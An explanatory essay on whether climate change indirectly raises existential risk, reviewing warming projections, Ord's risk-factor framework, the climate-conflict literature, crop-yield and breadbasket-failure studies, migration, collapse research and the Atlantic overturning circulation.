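# Climate change as an indirect existential risk: conflict, food and collapse

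## What does it mean to call climate change an indirect existential risk?

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the shifts in rainfall, sea level and extreme weather that come with it. People cause it mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. It is already killing people through heat and storms, and will kill more. A small group of philosophers and researchers ask whether warming could help cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Most of those who have tried to estimate the danger think warming is very unlikely to kill everyone through its physical effects alone. They disagree about whether it indirectly makes extinction or permanent collapse more likely, for instance by raising the chance of a war between great powers, or by leaving the survivors of another disaster with a climate in which they cannot rebuild.

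Much of the vocabulary comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and his book *The Precipice* (2020). Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the book's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential risk is one that threatens that potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but humanity could also survive with almost none of its potential left. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that brings down civilization and ruins the environment so badly that nobody can ever rebuild, leaving people to live as foragers for good.

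Writers on existential catastrophe do not all use the term in the same way, so Greaves surveys the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A workable definition, close to Ord's, covers human extinction and any unrecoverable loss of most of humanity's future potential. A famine that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet this definition if the rest of humanity recovered. Civilizational collapse, meaning a severe and widespread loss of population, institutions and industry, is likewise existential only if recovery never follows.

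Climate change poses a direct risk through the physical effects of warming, such as heat that the human body cannot survive, and an indirect risk through how people and states respond, such as by going to war. The distinction is a little blurred. Drought can wither a wheat crop without any human decision, but whether people then starve depends on grain stocks, trade and whether exporting governments block exports.

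### How much warming, and why it is unlikely to kill everyone

Two bodies publish the standard yearly projections. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, published the newer set in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). It projects 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C. The projection falls to 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and to 1.9°C if they also keep every net-zero promise they have announced. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) 2026 report, as summarized in IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), similarly projects 2.8°C this century under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries deliver their national pledges and continue with similar effort. Both bodies expect temperatures to keep rising after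 2100 under current policies.

Projected warming fell considerably after the Paris Agreement but has stopped falling. When governments signed the agreement a decade ago, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to the newspaper Dawn. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.8°C on current policies, down from 3.1°C the year before, and the 2026 edition did not lower that figure. John Halstead's long 2022 review of climate change and existential risk used a central figure of about 2.7°C on current policy, which still holds, and put the chance of 4°C at roughly 5%.

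Existential risk depends more on the top of the range of possible warming than on the middle, and the news about the top has been better since 2020. Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited* that the top depends on how much carbon people emit and how strongly the climate responds. Climate scientists express the response as the climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level. Without feedbacks, it would be about 1.2°C. With feedbacks, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) long estimated 1.5°C to 4.5°C, but gave that range only a two-thirds chance of being right, which left about a one-in-six chance that the sensitivity was higher. Even within that range, warming could be anywhere from 1.5°C to 9°C if carbon dioxide rose by between one and two doublings.

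The IPCC has since narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to between 2.5°C and 4°C, and thinks it 95% likely that the sensitivity is below 5°C. The same calculation with the new range gives warming of 2.5°C to 8°C, which is still worrying. The outlook for emissions has changed more. Many of the direst forecasts assumed RCP 8.5, the highest of four emissions pathways that climate modellers used, but Ord judges that the world is clearly not on it and is heading for somewhere between the lowest two. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Two full doublings of carbon dioxide, to about 1,120 parts per million compared with 412 in 2019, now look very unlikely this century.

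Warming would have to go far beyond 3°C to cause extinction directly. The known physical route is a self-reinforcing greenhouse effect, in which warmer oceans give off more water vapour and the vapour traps more heat. In episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord cited a *Nature* paper which found that a complete runaway, in which the oceans are lost, cannot happen at any level of carbon dioxide with the Sun as it is now. A "moist greenhouse" of about 40°C is also improbable, though a few models allow it. Permafrost and the methane ices on the seabed each hold more carbon than people have emitted so far, but scientists expect any release to be partial or to take centuries. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves might warm the planet by 9°C to 13°C, and in *The Precipice* Ord reckons that even 20°C of warming would leave many coastal regions habitable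 year-round.

Some doubt remains because the present rate of warming may be unprecedented, and the evidence from ancient hot climates dates from when the continents were arranged differently. Ord therefore put the existential risk from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 rather than zero. Halstead's estimate is lower.

### Measuring a risk factor

Climate change could contribute to an existential catastrophe indirectly, as a risk factor. A risk factor is anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one by itself. A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces the term to *The Precipice* and pairs it with "security factor", which is anything that lowers the probability. The standard example of a risk factor is great-power war, meaning war between the states with the largest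 economies and arsenals. Here those states are the United States, China, Russia and India, and Pakistan is often added because it has nuclear weapons.

Ord measures a factor by comparing two worlds. Take the probability of an existential catastrophe, from any cause, with the factor at its present level, and subtract the probability with the factor at its minimum. If X is an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, then

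contribution = Pr(X | factor at its present level) − Pr(X | factor at its minimum)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total existential risk this century is 10.0% on the present course of warming and would be 9.8% if warming were kept to a minimum. Climate change then contributes 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. This includes both direct and indirect risk. If the physical effects of heat accounted for 0.01 percentage points, the remaining 0.19 would be indirect risk.

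Suppose the worst warming still possible, the factor's maximum, would raise the total risk to 10.5%. Then a worsening climate could add another 0.5 percentage points, more than twice what removing the factor would subtract. Someone deciding what to work on would then care more about preventing extreme warming than about reducing the expected warming.

Applying the formula to climate takes two decisions that can change the answer. The first is what "minimum" means. A world with no warming is no longer possible, since even in UNEP's "lowest possible" scenario, as IIASA describes it, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century. The contribution covers all the danger from warming if the baseline is a pre-industrial climate, but only the danger governments could still avoid if the baseline is UNEP's scenario. The second figure must be smaller if risk rises with temperature. The other decision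 is what else differs between the two worlds. Governments able to cut emissions that fast would probably also be better at controlling pandemics and weapons, which would make their world safer for reasons that have little to do with temperature. Isolating the effect of climate requires imagining that such things stay fixed, and nobody can do that with much precision.

A risk factor can matter more than a direct threat because it affects the total risk. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6. If warming contributed 2% of that total, for example by worsening international relations, it would add a third of a percentage point, more than three times his figure for the direct risk from climate. War is a larger example. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that great-power war poses more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century, a hundred times the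 risk from all natural causes, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, which is about 1 in 10,000. This reasoning depends on the size of the total. Someone who thinks humanity faces a 1% risk this century would get 0.02 percentage points from the same 2% share, and could reasonably conclude that climate is a minor concern from the standpoint of existential risk alone.

The contributions of several risk factors also can't simply be added together. A catastrophe might happen only if a great-power war breaks out and a warmed climate then prevents recovery. If its probability is 1%, removing either the war or the warming lowers the risk by a full percentage point, so the two contributions sum to 2%, twice the actual risk. If either cause would be enough alone, the sum is too low instead, because removing one changes little while the other would still do the damage, and both look harmless. Climate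 change and war overlap in this way, since part of warming's contribution comes through war. The percentages in a list of risk factors may therefore sum to more or less than the total risk.

### The causal chains

The longest proposed chain of events runs through food and war. Warming cuts a harvest, so food prices rise and farm incomes fall. In a country with a weak government, some of the people who have lost their living join an armed group. This leads to civil conflict, meaning armed conflict between a government and a group within its country, which researchers usually count from 25 battle deaths a year. Neighbouring states or great powers then back opposite sides until their own forces fight each other. In a shorter version without the civil conflict, two states quarrel over water they share, as India and Pakistan share the Indus.

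Even a great-power war would not in itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with the arsenals of 2020 to human extinction, and of no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilization. But he now thinks stockpiles will most likely grow. Much of the danger he sees in great-power war presumably comes from what else it would bring, including engineered diseases and other new weapons.

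An indirect risk gets smaller with each step in the causal chain. Suppose that great-power war accounts for one percentage point of existential risk, that one such war in twenty grows out of a civil conflict, and that warming makes civil conflicts 10% more frequent. The first number has some basis in Ord's estimates, but the other two are invented. Warming would then add 0.005 percentage points of existential risk by this route, or 1 in 20,000. People who think the indirect risk is tiny have this kind of calculation in mind. Others reply that there are many routes, including some nobody has thought of, and that a world under several strains at once may collapse more easily than separate calculations suggest. Both points are fair, and the size of each effect is an empirical question.

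The next chain starts with displacement. Heat, failed farming and rising seas drive people from their homes, mostly within their own country but sometimes across a border. Where they arrive in large numbers, political opinion may turn against them, and against the international bodies and agreements needed to deal with other dangers. The resulting catastrophe might be unrelated to the weather, such as a pandemic that estranged governments failed to contain together. In *The Precipice*, Ord expected a shared emergency to bring states closer, but Covid made him less hopeful. He observes that the unity lasted for a few months before the response split along the old national and political lines.

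Warming might also lead to collapse without a great war, if crops failed in several major grain regions at once while storms, heat and debt weakened the states that would normally organize relief. Such a collapse would not be existential if people eventually recovered from it, even if recovery took centuries.

In the last chain, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, rather than warming, causes the collapse. The survivors then have to rebuild farming and industry on a hotter planet, without the trade, fertilizer and plant breeding that would have helped people adapt before the collapse. The heat would outlast the civilization that caused it, because carbon dioxide stays in the air long after factories stop. The past is a poor guide to the survivors' chances, since no society has ever had to start again in a climate warmer than today's. People lived through the swings in and out of the ice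 ages, and farming began about 12,000 years ago as the last cold period ended, but as Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues, all those swings were between today's temperature and colder ones.

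## Does a hotter climate cause more armed conflict?

The chain from a failed harvest to a great-power war depends on whether warming causes civil conflict, which is by far the most studied link. Hot countries have more civil wars than cold ones, but this is weak evidence that heat causes war, because hot countries also tend to be poorer and have weaker governments. The economists Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel, who have led much of this research, give the example of Norway and Nigeria, which differ in too many ways for anyone to list, let alone adjust for.

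Economists therefore compare Nigeria with Nigeria. They follow many places over many years, and ask whether each has more conflict in its hotter years than in its cooler ones. The usual model is

conflict(i, t) = β × climate(i, t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + error

where i is the place and t the year. The constant μ(i) absorbs whatever is fixed about a place, such as its terrain or colonial history. The constant θ(t) absorbs whatever happened everywhere in one year, such as a global recession. What remains is the question of whether an unusually hot year in one place brought unusually much conflict there, and β measures the answer. Since no rebel army can cause a heatwave, conflict can't be the cause and heat the effect.

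Researchers usually measure changes in climate in standard deviations (σ), where one σ is the typical year-to-year variation in a given place. If a district's average temperature usually varies by about 0.4°C from one year to the next, a year 0.8°C hotter than normal is a 2σ year. This lets researchers compare a small change in the tropics with a larger one in Central Asia.

### Should researchers control for income?

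Many studies of civil war control for income, since poor countries fight more. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel do not, because heat lowers income, and if lower income leads to war, holding income fixed removes part of the effect they want to measure. If heat caused war only by making people poorer, a model that controls for income would show no effect of heat.

Halvard Buhaug and others at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) want models of conflict to include political and economic conditions because they think those conditions explain most wars. *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars* (Buhaug 2010) attributes the wars to the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, weak economies and the end of the Cold War. A model that omits such factors might attribute the effects of politics to the weather, and it cannot show how much the weather matters compared with them.

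The Berkeley economists have the better argument about income when the aim is to measure warming as a risk factor. Warming's contribution includes any conflict it causes by making people poorer, so an estimate that removes this effect is too low. But Buhaug's question about relative importance also matters, particularly to a government deciding whether to spend money on cutting emissions or on making its institutions fairer.

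Researchers can avoid this problem by testing whether the same heat leads to less conflict where people are richer, instead of holding income fixed. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) did this in *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?*, comparing temperatures with recorded conflict across a grid of Africa from 1989 to 2019. Higher national income greatly reduced the effect of heat, which they took as a sign that a capable state matters. The result partly supports both camps, since heat seems to matter, but how much depends on the economic and political conditions that PRIO's researchers emphasize.

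### The dispute over African civil wars

The two camps first disagreed over sub-Saharan Africa. In *Warming Increases Risk of Civil War in Africa*, Satyanath, Burke and colleagues (2009) found that civil war was considerably more likely in warmer years between 1981 and 2002. Using climate projections, they concluded that it would become about 54% more common by 2030. They counted only major wars, for which the usual threshold is 1,000 battle deaths (Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, *Climate and Conflict*, 2025).

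Buhaug reran the 2009 analysis with other models and other measures of heat, drought and civil war, and called climate variability a "poor predictor of armed conflict". According to *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence*, his main complaints were that the 2009 analysis left out relevant violence in the Sahel, set the threshold for deaths too high, and relied on constants for each country. The analysis also covered two decades when Africa was warming and war was common. After 2000 the continent kept warming, but war became less common.

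Burke, Dykema and colleagues replied within the year in *Climate and Civil War* (2010). They reported that the original result holds with other climate data and other ways of coding major wars, and that Buhaug's preferred climate data make the link even stronger for 1981 to 2002. But they also conceded that the link weakened over the following decade, when African economies grew at an unprecedented rate and there were very few large wars.

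I think that concession matters more than the rest of the reply.

The 54% projection assumed that the link between heat and war would stay as strong until 2030, but it had weakened by 2010. Rapid economic growth is a plausible reason, given the later findings on income.

But Buhaug's results do not show that the effect is zero. Major civil wars are rare, so estimates of what causes them are imprecise. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel pointed out that the studies that found little effect in Africa had margins of error wide enough to include a large effect. Hsiang later developed this argument with the economist Kyle Meng. The African data were too sparse to settle the question. The recent rise in conflict around the world does not confirm the projection either, because a trend over a few years can have many causes.

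### What the pooled studies show

Pooling many studies is one way to get a more precise estimate. In 2013 Hsiang, Burke and Miguel collected 60 studies that compared each place with itself over time, and reanalysed some of the data with a common model. They separated interpersonal violence, such as assault and murder, from intergroup conflict, which ranged from riots and coups to civil war. For each standard deviation of warming or more extreme rainfall, the median estimate was a 4% increase in interpersonal violence and a 14% increase in intergroup conflict. All 27 modern estimates for temperature pointed towards more conflict in warmer conditions.

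An updated meta-analysis in 2015 covered 55 studies and estimated that interpersonal violence rises by 2.4% and intergroup conflict by 11.3% per standard deviation (σ) of warming. By 2024 the set had grown to 80 studies. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) reports a median effect of about 5% for intergroup conflict, from 47 studies, and 2% for interpersonal violence, from 27. It describes the new effects as roughly half the size of the earlier ones.

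The average may be lower still. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, in *Climate change and conflict*, project 4.9% to 9.8% more group conflict by 2050. Dividing this by the 2σ to 4σ of warming they had expected in 2013 gives just under 2.5% per σ. The International Growth Centre's post *Does climate change cause conflict* gives the same figure. The gap between 2.5% and 5% probably arises because the average gives more weight to precise studies, while the median counts every study equally.

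Before the 2024 figures came out, Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* had cut the 2015 estimate for intergroup conflict from 11.3% to 5% per σ. Projections vary widely with the estimate used. If each σ of warming multiplies the risk by the same factor, an estimate of 11.3% implies a 24% increase after 2σ and 53% after 4σ. An estimate of 5% implies increases of 10% and 22%, and 2.5% implies 5% and 10%.

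All of these are relative increases. If a country had a 4% chance of civil conflict in a given year (an invented number), a 24% increase would bring it to about 5%, and a 10% increase to 4.4%. The smaller increase would not turn a peaceful country into a violent one, but it could still lead to many more deaths across dozens of fragile countries over several decades.

### Was the 2015 estimate too high?

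Halstead cut the number because researchers may be more likely to report positive results, the meta-analysis may have coded some studies wrongly, and much of the evidence comes from Africa.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel had already checked for reporting bias in 2013. They included unpublished papers and found no strong sign of bias when they compared the statistical strength of studies with their sample sizes. In *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014), they tested how many missing studies it would take to overturn their result. They added copies of the most negative estimate in their collection to the 21 studies of intergroup conflict. Twenty copies reduced the average effect from about 11% to 8.2% per σ, and it took more than 80 to make it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

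This is good evidence that the effect is real, but weaker evidence about its size. Researchers can also inflate results by trying several versions of a model and reporting the most striking one. This leaves no missing studies to add, but it makes each published estimate somewhat too high. The pooled effect fell as more studies came in, which could mean that the early results were inflated or that the newer studies cover places or kinds of conflict that respond less to heat. Either way, the newer estimates support Halstead's 5% over the 11.3% he started from.

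Buhaug and colleagues reanalysed the 2013 data and found no statistically significant effect. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied that the reanalysis contained its own mistakes. A mismatch between upper- and lower-case letters in a variable name had dropped a large positive estimate. More seriously, Buhaug's group had treated the spread of results across studies as if it were the uncertainty in their average. For example, the ages of 100 people aged 1 to 100 vary widely, but the average is still close to 50.

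The corrected results depend heavily on which effects one counts. Using Buhaug's selection of studies, Hsiang and colleagues found that a 1σ change in climate raised civil conflict by 10% in the same year and by 3.9% in the following year. When they added the effects of both years in a single model, the increase was 4.1%, or 11.2% for temperature alone. All four estimates are positive and statistically significant, but a reasonable choice of method can more than halve the result.

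In the 2013 data, 90% of the estimated effects across studies fell between a 5% decrease in intergroup conflict and a 32% increase. We can therefore be confident that heat raises conflict on average without knowing whether it will do so in a particular country.

Relying on Africa does not seem to have inflated the average. In Burke and colleagues' pool of 20 African studies, one standard deviation of warming raises conflict by 3% to 5%, which is no higher than the median for all regions. The objection is stronger when someone applies the average to rich or powerful states, since estimates from Mali or Kenya are weak evidence about China or the United States. Civil war is rare in rich countries, and the 2013 review found no strong dependence on climate there.

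### Where the experts agree

In 2019 eleven scholars who had reached different conclusions about climate and conflict, including Burke and Buhaug, tried to establish what they agreed on. Each gave an interview of six to eight hours and made separate probability judgements, and the group then met for two days. Even the sceptics accepted that climate had influenced some of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century, and the scholars' best estimates of that share ranged from 3% to 20%. These judgements are not independent evidence, since the scholars had all read much the same studies.

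Halstead describes a similar consensus that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil conflict than poverty or weak states. Researchers still disagree strongly about how important climate will become.

### How much did climate change contribute to the war in Syria?

Syria is the most famous supposed case of a climate war. A severe drought between 2007 and 2010 ruined farms and drove people into the cities, and civil war followed in 2011. In *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, Hsiang and Burke (2025) calculated how much of the risk of conflict came from human-caused climate change.

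They started with an earlier finding that winter rainfall during the drought was 2.48σ below normal, and that climate change accounted for 44% of the shortfall, or 1.08σ. The 2015 meta-analysis implied that each σ of persistent drought raises the risk of conflict by about 3.5%. Multiplying 1.08 by 3.5% gives a 3.8% increase in risk from climate change, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1% to 7.3%. The natural part of the drought added 4.9%. If Syria's risk of civil war had been 10% without the drought (again an invented number), the whole drought would have raised it to about 10.9%, and climate change would account for about 0.4 percentage points of the increase.

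The calculation assumes that Syria responds to drought as an average country does. It also leaves out the unusual heat of those years, because nobody had worked out how much of it humans had caused. Persistent heat had a much larger effect than drought in the same meta-analysis (about 11% per σ), so the full contribution of climate change could be considerably higher. But the effect sizes come from 2015, before the pooled estimates fell. Hsiang and Burke conclude that climate change had a discernible effect but was unlikely to be responsible for most of the risk.

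### From hot years to a hotter century

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short-term weather. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* makes the same point about the wider literature and calls for more work on lasting changes in climate. A farmer who loses one harvest to heat may borrow money and wait for a better year. If every year is hot, the farmer may switch crops, install irrigation or move away, which would make the long-run effect on conflict smaller than the short-run effect. But repeated bad years can also exhaust savings and dry up wells, so they could do more damage than the same number of isolated bad years.

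Evidence is mixed on whether people adapt to the effect of climate on conflict. Burke and colleagues report that conflict in India became less sensitive to the monsoon after the government guaranteed work to rural people, and that irrigation weakened the link between rainfall and violence in Indonesia. In Mexico, cash payments to poor families weakened the effect of heat on murder, but the effect returned to its old level over the next five years. Burke and colleagues also find that effects tend to be larger in studies covering longer periods, which suggests that people do not adapt automatically even over a decade. Economic growth should help, but warming may slow growth in the poorest countries, where heat has the strongest effect on conflict.

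The estimates are even less informative about wars between states. Such wars have been rare since 1945, which Halstead notes is why researchers have mostly studied civil conflict. The pooled category of intergroup conflict covers riots, communal violence and civil wars, so its 5% per σ can't be applied to the chance of a war between China and the United States. Any effect on that chance would require a further step, from civil conflict to war between great powers, which these studies do not measure.

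The method is also poor at detecting the effects of global shocks. The constant θ(t) removes whatever affects every place in the same year, so that a worldwide recession does not distort the results. But it would also remove much of the effect of a worldwide jump in food prices, even one caused by bad weather. The panel studies can detect when a drought leads to fighting in one province of Kenya, but they could largely miss the effect of harvests failing on several continents at once.

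## Could food shocks, displacement or collapse become permanent?

If harvests failed on several continents at once, food prices would jump within weeks. Most research on crops and climate is about the gradual loss of yield as the world warms, which leaves farmers time to change crops and governments time to invest. A world that copes with this gradual loss could still cope badly with a multiple breadbasket failure, in which several major grain-producing regions have poor harvests at the same time.

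### How much food would warming cost?

The broadest estimate of the gradual loss comes from *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren, Hsiang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected yields of six staple crops from more than 12,600 regions in 54 countries, and their data cover two-thirds of the world's crop calories. They used these records to infer how farmers would adapt, whereas older crop models had to assume this. They supposed that a region that becomes hotter and richer will respond to heat as equally hot and rich regions do now.

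One study found that each degree of global warming cuts food production by 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. If emissions peak around 2040 and then slowly decline, yields in 2100 will be 11% lower than they would have been without further warming, according to The Express Tribune (2025). With much higher emissions, the loss is nearly a quarter. Adaptation and rising incomes offset only 12% of the loss in the moderate case and 34% in the severe one.

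In the severe case, yields fall by up to 41% in today's rich breadbaskets and by 28% in the poorest regions. Carbon Brief's *Staple crops yields face substantial losses in warming world even with adaptation* explains that breadbasket farmers aim for high yields rather than resilience. They also have little experience of extreme heat. The poorest regions suffer because many people there depend on cassava, which yields less almost everywhere it now grows.

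All of these losses are relative to a world without further warming, not to today. Cereal yields have risen by 200% or more in 60 years, and Halstead thinks it reasonable to expect another 100% over the next 80. He therefore concludes that at 4°C people would very probably still have more food on average than they do now.

Halstead's conclusion still holds under the newer, gloomier yield figures, but only if yields keep rising quickly. If yields would otherwise double by 2100, but warming cuts them by a quarter and the population grows by 25% (close to the UN's projection), food per person would be 20% higher than today (2 × 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2). If yields would otherwise rise by only half, it would be 10% lower. Farmers could make up some of a shortfall by planting more land or moving crops towards the poles. But Halstead cites evidence that yields of some crops are levelling off. The projections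 of food consumption he uses also end in 2050, at about 2.4°C of warming, so his claim about 4°C is a plausible extrapolation.

Ending farming altogether would take far more heat. Halstead assumed that staple crops die at a sustained 40°C and calculated how much global warming would destroy eight months of the growing season in each of ten cities. The results ranged from 9°C in Kochi, in southern India, to 31°C in Shenyang, in north-eastern China. The test understates the risk, because a few days above the limit can kill a crop and because it leaves out drought, pests and soil. Even so, these figures are far above the warming now expected.

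### What if several harvests fail together?

Nine regions, including the United States, Brazil, China and India, grew 56% of the world's wheat and maize and 73% of its soybeans in 2012, according to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*. In 2018, Tigchelaar and colleagues calculated the chance that the four largest maize producers would all lose more than a tenth of their harvests in the same year. It is close to zero today but rises to 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C, according to Sustainability Times' *We need to imagine food system collapse scientists say*.

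The 86% is less alarming than it looks because Tigchelaar and colleagues measured losses against today's average yield and assumed that breeders never make maize more tolerant of heat. At 4°C the average harvest would then be so low that an ordinary year would count as a failure. Most of the 86% therefore reflects the same gradual loss of yield.

Gaupp and colleagues (2019), whose work Halstead also reviews, came closer to isolating bad weather. They counted a failure whenever conditions in all five of a crop's breadbaskets were at least as bad as those associated with a bottom-quarter harvest. At 2°C of warming, such failures would occur about every 15 years for wheat instead of every 43, and more than once every two years for maize instead of once every 16. But a bottom-quarter harvest is only mediocre. The combined maize loss would be about 20 million tonnes, or 2% of world production.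 By comparison, the world lost 56 million tonnes in 1988, mostly because of the American drought. The study doesn't show how often disastrous harvests will coincide.

In a newer estimate reported by Agronom.info, the chance of simultaneous droughts across the maize-growing regions this century is 52% to 60%, depending on emissions. The narrow range suggests that cutting emissions would reduce this risk only slightly. Droughts do not always ruin harvests, because farmers irrigate and keep improving their seed. So far, year-to-year swings in world crop production have been getting smaller, according to Baking Business' *Threat of simultaneous global drought events sparks fear*.

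Halstead answers the worry about shocks by arguing that they will strike a world with much larger harvests. If yields have doubled, a 20% loss still leaves 60% more than today. But by then a larger population will depend on the doubled harvest, and will still lose a fifth of it. Rich countries could absorb much of the loss by feeding less grain to animals. Poor countries could buy the freed grain only if they could afford it and exporters were willing to sell.

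The size of the world harvest can be a poor guide to how much food importing countries can buy. In 2008 the world rice harvest was good, but India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales, importers rushed to buy, and the price roughly tripled within months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries trade a fifth of the world's grain and that the harvest falls by 5%, all of it in exporting countries. If the exporters keep their own people fully fed, exports fall by a quarter. A country that imports half its grain would lose an eighth of its supply, and its poorest people would lose more.

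Halstead's average therefore does not rule out severe famine in poor importing countries, but it is better evidence against a worldwide famine that threatens civilization. The global death rate from famine has fallen about a hundredfold since the 1960s, and countries with incomes above $5,000 per person now tend to avoid famine. For a food shock to do permanent damage, it would have to set off something else, such as a great war.

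### Where would displaced people go?

Most people who flee a flood or a failed harvest stay in their own country, often within a day's travel of home. Crossing a border takes money, papers and usually a contact on the other side, and many flood victims want to go back and rebuild. Drought can reduce long-distance migration by leaving families too poor to pay for the journey. The World Bank's *Groundswell* (2021) projected that up to 216 million people across six regions might move within their own countries by 2050, and that early action on emissions and development could cut the number by as much as 80%.

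Older forecasts described similar numbers of people as refugees. The British environmentalist Norman Myers predicted around 200 million refugees by mid-century, largely by counting people in places that rising seas or drought would threaten and assuming they would leave. Critics objected that people also build sea walls, change jobs or stay in danger because they cannot afford to go. It is also hard to say who counts as a climate migrant, since a farmer who moves to the city after a drought may have wanted a city wage anyway.

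The evidence that migration causes conflict is mixed. *Refugees and the Spread of Civil War* (Salehyan and Gleditsch, 2006) found that countries hosting refugees from their neighbours had a higher risk of civil war, partly because fighters and weapons crossed the border too. *Reexamining the Effect of Refugees on Civil Conflict* (Zhou and Shaver, 2021) used more detailed data on where refugees lived and found no such increase in violence. Both studies mainly concern people fleeing wars, who are more likely than flood victims to bring a conflict with them.

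A political backlash against migration in powerful countries may matter more for existential risk than fighting around refugee camps. About 1.3 million people applied for asylum in Europe in 2015, roughly one for every 400 residents, and their arrival divided European governments for years. Climate-related migration could strain cooperation between governments in the same way, even if few of the migrants crossed a border. But nobody has measured how much such strains raise the chance of a great-power war or a badly handled pandemic.

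### Could these crises add up to a collapse?

Studying food, migration and war separately could miss how one crisis worsens another. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) centres on this concern and calls for research on the worst outcomes, including societal collapse and human extinction. Its research agenda covers extreme long-term climate states, mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and assessments that combine climate with other catastrophic threats. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) gives one reason to think the subject is neglected. More than 60% of IPCC authors who responded to a survey expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, but fewer than a tenth of the mentions of temperature rise in existing reports concerned 3°C or more.

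Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study such outcomes but denied that science and public debate neglect them, pointing to the heavy use of the extreme emissions pathway RCP 8.5. Both sides have a point, because many papers feed extreme emissions into models of crops or flooding, but very few examine how a government or a trading system would break down. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worried that the agenda could make people feel hopeless. That is a reason to present the results carefully, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

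Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2024), in *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, tried to map how climate change could lead to collapse through food shortages. They screened about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 to 2019. Nine dealt with starvation, 20 with deaths in conflict and 12 with emigration. They drew a diagram of causes and effects for each study, then merged the diagrams into one with 39 variables, 105 links and about 32,000 feedback loops. In one loop, hunger leads to conflict, which disrupts farming and causes more hunger.

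Kemp calls the study by Richards and colleagues perhaps the best of its kind, but it can't show that collapse is likely. The arrows in its diagram don't indicate strengths or delays, so a loop that doubles a famine looks the same as one that makes it 1% worse. Richards and colleagues also found no study that linked starvation, conflict or emigration to collapse, because no modern society has collapsed in the sense they use. The diagram is most useful for showing what a quantitative model would have to include.

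*Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report by British actuaries and climate scientists at the University of Exeter, includes a table that grades possible harms from "limited" to "extreme". The "extreme" row, shown in launch slides from the actuaries' professional body (IFoA, 2025), lists more than 4 billion deaths beside warming of 3°C or more by 2050. A reader could easily take this as a forecast that such warming would kill half of humanity.

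Four billion deaths is the point at which IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* classes mortality as extreme, not a forecast. According to a clarification on the report's web page, each column has its own scale, so giving two outcomes the same rating does not imply that one causes the other. Trust and colleagues did not project deaths, because they found too little research on mass mortality from interacting risks.

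The report warns that the world economy could shrink by 50% between 2070 and 2090. Halstead prefers models that add up damage sector by sector, which estimate a loss of about 5% of output for 4°C of warming. Some statistical studies estimate a loss near 25%. The actuaries object that standard models leave out many of the worst risks, and Halstead accepts that his preferred ones omit tipping points and conflict. These omissions are a good reason to think 5% is too low, but they are not evidence that the loss would be as high as 50%.

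### What if the Atlantic circulation collapsed?

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. The northern water sinks because it is cold and salty. Warming and meltwater make it lighter, so less of it sinks and the current weakens. Past some threshold, the weakening could continue by itself, because the current also brings the salt that helps the water sink.

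A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic. The larger danger is that it would probably weaken the Indian and West African monsoons, on which well over a billion people depend for food. In 2022 Halstead put the chance of collapse at 1% to 5% for 4°C of warming, based on models that he thought probably understated the chance.

*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker et al., 2025) tested 34 climate models with extreme greenhouse gas levels and large additions of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped, because winds in the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The paper concludes that a collapse this century is unlikely. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections* (Drijfhout et al., 2025) examines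 projections beyond 2100. The deep circulation shut down in every model it examined with high emissions, and in some with moderate or low emissions, leaving only a weak, shallow current.

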